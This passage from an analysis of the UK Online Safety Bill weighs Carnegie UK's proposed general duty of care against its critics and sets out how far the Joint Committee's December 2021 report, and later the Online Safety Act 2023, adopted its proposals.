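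Three of the new clauses, on the timing of assessments, complaints and record-keeping, were mostly instructions to move text from elsewhere in the draft. Carnegie was still working on the complaints duties. The definition of "priority harm" referred to Schedule 3, while clause 4A referred to Schedule 3A. Woods and Perrin (2021) acknowledged that they had not followed up every cross-reference and apologised for any errors. Ofcom or the government's drafters could easily have corrected the numbering, but choosing the priority harms was a political decision that Carnegie had left to others.

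### The case against a general duty

The main objections to a general duty were made before 10 November, so none of them is about the wording of clause 4A, but they are still useful for testing it.

In *Written evidence submitted by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport*, DCMS and the Home Office said that the draft's duties together covered the same elements as the duty of care in the White Paper. They argued that these duties, because they were more specific, would give companies and Ofcom "greater legal certainty" and make the rules easier to enforce.

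The point about certainty has some merit, because a company can plan more easily for a duty to take down illegal content than for a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. But the suicide example shows that the draft did not cover the same ground. Carnegie proposed to provide certainty by keeping the two strongest specific duties and listing the priority harms in the Bill. That proposal was incomplete without the list, although the government had not yet named most of its own priority content either.

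Woods and colleagues quoted a warning from Richard Heaton, a former head of the government's bill drafters, that a short Act is no simpler if readers must also consult complicated regulations. The warning also applies to their own redraft, because companies would have needed Ofcom's risk profiles and codes to understand what the general duty required, even though the redraft removed several powers to make regulations.

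Dorries raised a more basic objection. When Lord Knight suggested on 4 November returning to a single duty of care in place of the multiple safety duties, she replied, "It does not work." She said that the government had tested the idea legally, that the definitions were very hard to make tight, and that the idea had not got past parliamentary counsel, the lawyers who draft government bills. She advised the Committee to focus on other parts of the Bill.

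This is good evidence that the idea had run into trouble inside government, but Dorries did not explain the legal reasoning, so nobody outside could check it. Parliament had enacted a general duty in 1974, so the difficulty must have lain in applying one to online harm. Six days later, Woods and colleagues praised the commitment to teamwork that ministers had made at the same hearing, but did not address what Dorries had said about counsel. Their draft was in effect their reply. It defined harm, qualified the duty and kept two of the specific duties that Knight had asked about replacing. It is not known whether counsel would have accepted it.

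Gavin Millar QC, a media law specialist, objected to the whole idea of an online duty of care and said that Carnegie's general duty would lead "goodness knows where". He told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill on 21 October that the duty in negligence is simple because it requires a defendant not to cause foreseeable harm to a claimant. Online, a company that acts to protect one person may restrict the speech or privacy of another. The law then has to balance their interests, and he thought clauses 12 to 14 of the draft were a belated attempt to deal with this problem.

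In *Written evidence submitted by Gavin Millar QC*, Millar responded to Carnegie's September proposal, which he cited in a footnote. He explained that the law presumes people may speak, and that anyone who restricts them must justify it. He wanted Parliament to name specific kinds of seriously harmful content, such as hate speech and the encouragement of self-harm, and to give companies powers over only those kinds.

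Carnegie's redraft made free expression and privacy one of the Bill's objectives and required companies to assess their effect on both. It also qualified the duty with "appropriate" and "reasonable", so it was not the unconditional duty that Millar described. But the redraft did not adopt his presumption in favour of speech. Carnegie said in its notes that the rights assessment would inform the foundation duty, yet the central sentence of clause 4A required companies to act on the risk assessment and did not mention the rights assessment. Carnegie had also deleted the draft's duty to have regard to free expression, a weak duty but one that applied directly to a company's safety decisions. Millar's criticism still stands on this point, though a short addition to clause 4A would have answered much of it.

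Harbinja's objection on 23 September was partly about language. She called the analogy between tripping on a floor and speech on the internet "completely inadequate", and feared that the phrase "duty of care" would bring in ideas that courts had developed for other purposes. She preferred wording such as a "duty to take steps". Clause 4A came close to this by requiring companies to take appropriate steps, and the phrase "duty of care" appeared in the opening clauses instead. But Carnegie added "reasonably foreseeable" to strengthen the connection with other duties of care, a connection she wanted to avoid.

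Livingstone gave the best reason for accepting a general duty despite these legal difficulties. She told the same hearing that risks do not reach victims "under separate boxes". One risk leads to another, often across several platforms. Carnegie's single assessment was well suited to capturing these links, which Millar's list of defined harms would miss.

The free-speech organisation Index on Censorship opposed the duty of care in any form. Its *Right to Type* (June 2021) argued that anything legal to say or print should be legal to type. It rejected Woods and Perrin's comparison between a social network and a public place such as a bar, because the law does not expect a publican to stop customers saying offensive things. It also argued that companies facing heavy fines would remove lawful speech to be safe, and that their algorithms would miss irony and context. Index wanted to confine the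 Bill to illegal content.

Carnegie UK had already told a Commons committee in September that it wanted to "regulate the distribution system not censor individual items of content". In the suicide example, the company could do this by changing what it recommends while leaving the pages available. Clause 4A did not require companies to remove lawful posts.

The redraft did not prevent companies from removing material either, and removal may be the cheapest way for a cautious company to show that it has acted. In one respect the redraft increased the danger that Index described, because a company could no longer tolerate harmful material, as clause 11 allowed. It would have to take reasonable steps against the harm, on more services and possibly at a lower threshold of seriousness. The published rights assessment would have helped Ofcom and the public notice excessive removal, but the amendments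 set no separate penalty for it.

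## How far the Joint Committee's report took up the proposals

The Joint Committee published its report on 14 December 2021, five weeks after Carnegie UK released its amendments. The Committee agreed with Carnegie about most of the draft's individual faults and wanted to put a set of aims at the front of the Bill. But it recommended several narrower requirements and binding codes of practice rather than one general duty on companies.

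The table compares Carnegie's main proposals with the Committee's recommendations. The numbers in brackets are paragraphs or chapters of the Committee's report.

| Carnegie UK's proposal | The Committee's recommendation | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|
| Place a general duty on every provider | Require providers to identify and mitigate foreseeable risks from design (82) | In part |
| State the Bill's aims at the front | Begin with seven core safety objectives (52) | In full |
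| Delete clause 11 and rely on the general duty | Delete clause 11 and require systems to reduce risk in listed areas (176) | In part |
| Define harm to include harm to society | Cover public health, elections and hatred based on protected characteristics (52, 176) | In part |
| Raise the standard of companies' risk assessments | Have Ofcom set binding minimum standards (ch. 8) | In full |
| Replace service categories with risk profiles | Replace them as the main basis for companies' duties (246) | In full |
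| Let companies depart from a code if they can justify it | Make the codes binding (358) | No |
| Bring paid advertising into scope | Delete the exclusion (268–271) | In full |
| Cover fraud, including fraudulent advertising | Require companies to tackle fraud proactively, and include advertising (194, 268–271) | In full |
| Delete ministers' powers to direct the codes and guide Ofcom | Delete both powers (377) | In full |
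| Start any new priority with evidence from Ofcom | Restrict ministers' power to add priority offences (ch. 4) | In part |

Six of the eleven proposals appear in full in the Joint Committee's report. The general duty, which was central to Carnegie's redraft, is not one of the six.

### Aims for Ofcom and duties for companies

Paragraphs 51 to 61 concerned the structure of the Bill. The Committee thought the draft's complexity might make the public less willing to accept the law and make compliance harder for companies that wanted to comply. It therefore recommended opening the Bill with core safety objectives. Ofcom would aim to improve online safety by ensuring that service providers:

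- comply with UK law and do not endanger public health or national security;
- give children a higher level of protection than adults;
- identify and mitigate the risk of reasonably foreseeable harm from the operation and design of their platforms;
- respond to the disproportionate harm that people experience because of protected characteristics;
- make their systems safe by design;
- safeguard freedom of expression and privacy;
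- are transparent and accountable about online safety.

Each of the four objectives in Carnegie's clause 1A has a counterpart in this list. The third item also closely resembles clause 4A, the foundation duty, which would have required companies to act against "reasonably foreseeable harms arising through the operation" of their services.

However, the Committee used those words to describe Ofcom's goal, whereas Carnegie had used them to impose an obligation on companies. If a company ignored an obvious risk that no specific duty or code covered, Ofcom could not fine it for missing one of Ofcom's own objectives, and would first have to write or amend a code. Under clause 4A, Ofcom could have acted on the company's failure to take reasonable steps.

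Carnegie had also addressed its opening objectives to Ofcom, so the Committee did not weaken that part of the plan. But it left out the general foundation duty that was supposed to follow them. The omission was deliberate, since its report described the duty before choosing a different structure.

Politics may have influenced this choice. Nadine Dorries, the Secretary of State, had told the Committee in November that a single duty of care did not work. A Committee that wanted ministers to accept most of its report had a reason to avoid the one change she had already rejected. In Carnegie's response to the report, Walsh and her co-authors praised the members for avoiding recommendations that "could scupper the Bill entirely".

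### How much of the general duty paragraph 82 supplied

Paragraph 82 came closest to a replacement for the foundation duty. It would have given service providers a specific responsibility to identify reasonably foreseeable risks of harm from the design of their platforms and to take proportionate steps against them. Ofcom would have had to write a mandatory "Safety by Design" code explaining what this involved.

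The Committee suggested several risks for the code to cover, with possible remedies:

- If recommendation algorithms led people into "rabbit holes", companies could let users switch off some recommendations or could introduce more varied material.
- If posts spread too fast for moderators to check them, companies could slow down sharing or limit how often a user could forward a post with one click.
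- If default location settings helped an abuser find a victim of domestic violence, companies could make strong privacy settings the default.

These remedies don't depend on deciding whether any particular post is harmful. The Committee gave the example of an algorithm that keeps showing pictures of cats to a cat-lover and may also keep showing pictures of self-harm to a vulnerable teenager. Carnegie had argued this since 2018, and on this point the Committee adopted Carnegie's systemic approach almost entirely.

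In Perrin's example, an adult searches for information about suicide. Under paragraph 82, the search company would have had to consider whether its algorithm created a foreseeable risk by repeatedly recommending similar pages, even if each page was lawful and none glorified suicide. The company's obligation in this case would have been much the same as under clause 4A.

The two texts differ more when the harm is not caused by design. Suppose a company cuts its team of moderators in half, or employs nobody who can read the language in which some of its users are being threatened. Clause 4A would have applied in both cases because it covered "the operation" of a service. A regulator could perhaps stretch "design" to cover staffing, but the company would have a good argument that staffing is not design. Other duties might have applied if the failure involved illegal content or children.

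The Committee's design duty in paragraph 82 was also one requirement among several, with no other duties beneath it. It was broad enough to cover new features, which gave it some of the durability Perrin wanted from a general duty, but it could not have served as a fallback for every gap elsewhere in the Bill. It would have done most of what a general duty would do for harms caused by algorithms and product features, but much less for harms caused by how a company runs its business.

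### Binding codes

The Committee and Carnegie disagreed outright about codes of practice. Carnegie had kept and tightened the White Paper's "comply or explain" model, which let a company use its own method if it could justify doing so. The Committee wanted the codes to bind companies. Under its proposal, Ofcom alone would decide how much flexibility to allow, and both Houses of Parliament would have to approve every code.

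Baroness Kidron, a member of the Committee, presented this as one of the report's main achievements. She argued in PoliticsHome on the day the report came out that mandatory codes would return power to Parliament and Ofcom. She blamed the existing problem on the technology sector's freedom to decide what people see and to manipulate their preferences.

With binding codes, companies know what they have to do, and Ofcom does not have to argue with a large company's lawyers about whether some alternative is equally good. Binding codes would also have given companies more of the "greater legal certainty" that the government had claimed as a benefit of its separate duties.

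Binding codes fit poorly with the theory behind the duty of care, which left companies to decide how to reduce harm. They require Ofcom to specify more of the methods and to keep up with new products, and each revision would need parliamentary time. Carnegie's model would have suited a company that had found a better safety measure than Ofcom's, while the Committee's would have worked better against a company looking for excuses.

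### Clause 11 and harm to society

The Committee recommended removing clause 11, as Carnegie had proposed. Companies would instead need "proportionate systems and processes" to identify and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks of harm from activities defined in the Bill. This would be much stronger than a duty to publish a policy and follow it, because a company could not comply simply by announcing that it tolerated racist abuse.

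The new requirement was still narrower than Carnegie's. The Committee wanted the definitions to refer to areas of law already recognised offline, or to accepted grounds for restricting freedom of expression. Its examples included:

- abuse or the stirring up of hatred based on protected characteristics;
- threats that a reasonable person would fear might be carried out;
- material promoting self-harm or eating disorders;
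- disinformation that endangers public health or undermines the integrity of elections.

The Committee in effect combined Carnegie's approach with Gavin Millar's. It adopted Carnegie's duty to run systems that reduce foreseeable risk, but limited that duty to a list, as Millar wanted. This partly addressed his worry that a general duty would lead "goodness knows where", though the examples were broad and he might have found several too vague.

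The list also gave Carnegie part of what it wanted on societal harm. Dorries had said that such harm was too hard to define, and the Committee avoided the problem by naming particular cases. Perrin's hypothetical platform, which was openly racist but stayed within the law, would probably have had to act under the item on abuse and hatred. Carnegie's definition was broader and covered damage to relations between groups and to democratic debate in general, even where nobody had stirred up hatred or lied about an election.

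Carnegie wanted to keep the draft's protections for journalism and democratic debate (clauses 13 and 14) and let Ofcom decide which services they covered. The Committee instead preferred a single requirement to protect content likely to be in the public interest, including whistleblowing (307).

### Risk, categories and advertising

Carnegie UK's September submission, *Evidence to Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), proposed a mild remedy for poor risk assessments. The Committee was at least as firm as the November redraft. It recommended that Ofcom set binding minimum standards for the accuracy and completeness of assessments and be able to order a company to redo a bad one. It said that a company should not be able to underestimate its risks without fear of sanction.

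Companies' assessments would follow the risk profiles that Ofcom drew up. Like Carnegie, though in different words, the Committee also proposed that those profiles replace Category 1 and the other categories as the main way of deciding what each service had to do. The profiles would take account of a service's reach, users, business model and safety record as well as its size, so a small but dangerous forum would face stricter requirements than a large, low-risk one.

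The Committee wanted to delete the exclusion of advertising in clause 39. Ofcom would act against platforms that consistently carried harmful advertisements, while the Advertising Standards Authority would continue to deal with advertisers and the content of individual advertisements. Carnegie had suggested almost the same division of labour. The Committee also proposed adding fraud to the offences that companies had to tackle proactively, alongside terrorism and child sexual abuse.

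The Committee recommended extending the Bill in ways that had not been central to Carnegie's campaign. UK Parliament's *Big tech has failed its chance to self-regulate* (2021), a public summary of the recommendations, said the Bill's requirements should also apply to other online services that children were likely to use. This would have covered every pornographic website, including those where users could not post anything.

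### Ministers, Parliament and the courts

The Committee accepted Carnegie's argument about the two ministerial powers that Carnegie had called "simply egregious": the power to change codes to reflect government policy and the power to give Ofcom guidance. It said that these powers allowed too much interference with Ofcom's independence and that the Bill should contain neither.

The Committee was less strict about priority content. Carnegie wanted every new priority to begin with evidence from Ofcom. The Committee would have let the Secretary of State add priority offences in exceptional circumstances, after consulting a new joint committee of Parliament and with the approval of both Houses. Perrin had supported the idea of such a committee in September.

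The Committee rejected Perrin's advice against letting individuals enforce the duties in the civil courts. It acknowledged that going to court is expensive but still wanted users to be able to sue a provider that failed to meet its obligations. This departed substantially from Carnegie's model, which had left enforcement to the regulator since its first proposals.

### Carnegie's response and the question of influence

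Carnegie UK welcomed the report on the day it appeared. On the foundation duty, Walsh and her co-authors were pleased that "much of the detail" in the recommendations "aligns with our intention". They cited as examples the new safety objectives and their connection with Ofcom's codes and powers.

This is fair but incomplete. The Committee tried to connect the objectives, risk assessments and codes, as Carnegie had asked in September, and the words "much of" and "intention" allow for differences. But someone who read only the response could easily have concluded that the Committee had recommended the foundation duty under another name. The response did not mention that the general duty was missing, that the codes would be binding or that users would be able to sue.

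Carnegie was more careful about clause 11. It said the Committee's "approach and language" matched its own recommendations, which is true of the phrase "reasonably foreseeable risks of harm". It then promised to examine how far the Committee's examples corresponded to its wider definition of harm, so it had noticed that they might differ.

It is harder to establish how much of the report can be credited to Carnegie UK. The clearest evidence is in paragraphs 53, 55 and 58, where the Committee drew on Carnegie's work when discussing the Bill's structure. These paragraphs show that members considered the amendments Carnegie had written specifically for the Committee. They are also good evidence that Carnegie influenced the debate about a general duty, the proposal that the Committee did not adopt in full.

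On other points, Carnegie was one of many making similar arguments. Financial regulators had also asked for the Bill to cover fraudulent advertising, and Livingstone had asked for minimum standards for risk assessments. Ofcom had warned about ministerial intervention, and critics on opposite sides of the free-speech debate disliked clause 11. Carnegie credited "Carnegie UK and others" with the arguments about complexity, and described a growing consensus on the improvements the Bill needed. Carnegie had worked on the subject for almost four years and probably helped to create that consensus, but the Committee could have reached many of the same recommendations without Carnegie's work.

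### What became of the shared proposals

The Committee expected a reply within two months, but the UK Government took three and responded on 17 March 2022, the day it introduced the revised Bill. Ministers added a duty on the largest services to tackle fraudulent advertising and listed more priority offences in the Bill itself. They kept the separate safety duties, the categories of service, the power to direct Ofcom on its codes, and a revised duty on legal content harmful to adults.

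In its *Submission to Online Safety Bill Committee*, sent to MPs in May 2022, Carnegie UK said it was pleased with the treatment of many of its recommendations to the Joint Committee, but it still proposed amendments.

In November 2022 the government dropped the duty on legal content harmful to adults, the successor to clause 11 of the draft Bill. It relied instead on companies enforcing their own terms and giving adults tools to filter what they saw. It did not introduce the stronger duty that Carnegie and the Committee had wanted in place of clause 11.

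The Bill became law on 26 October 2023 as the Online Safety Act 2023. Under section 1, which sets out the regime's purpose, the duties on providers seek to make services "safe by design". The section also covers free expression, privacy, transparency, accountability and higher protection for children, all of which were among the Committee's core safety objectives. The Act kept categories of service and a narrower version of the power to direct Ofcom. It contains no general duty on companies to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm.
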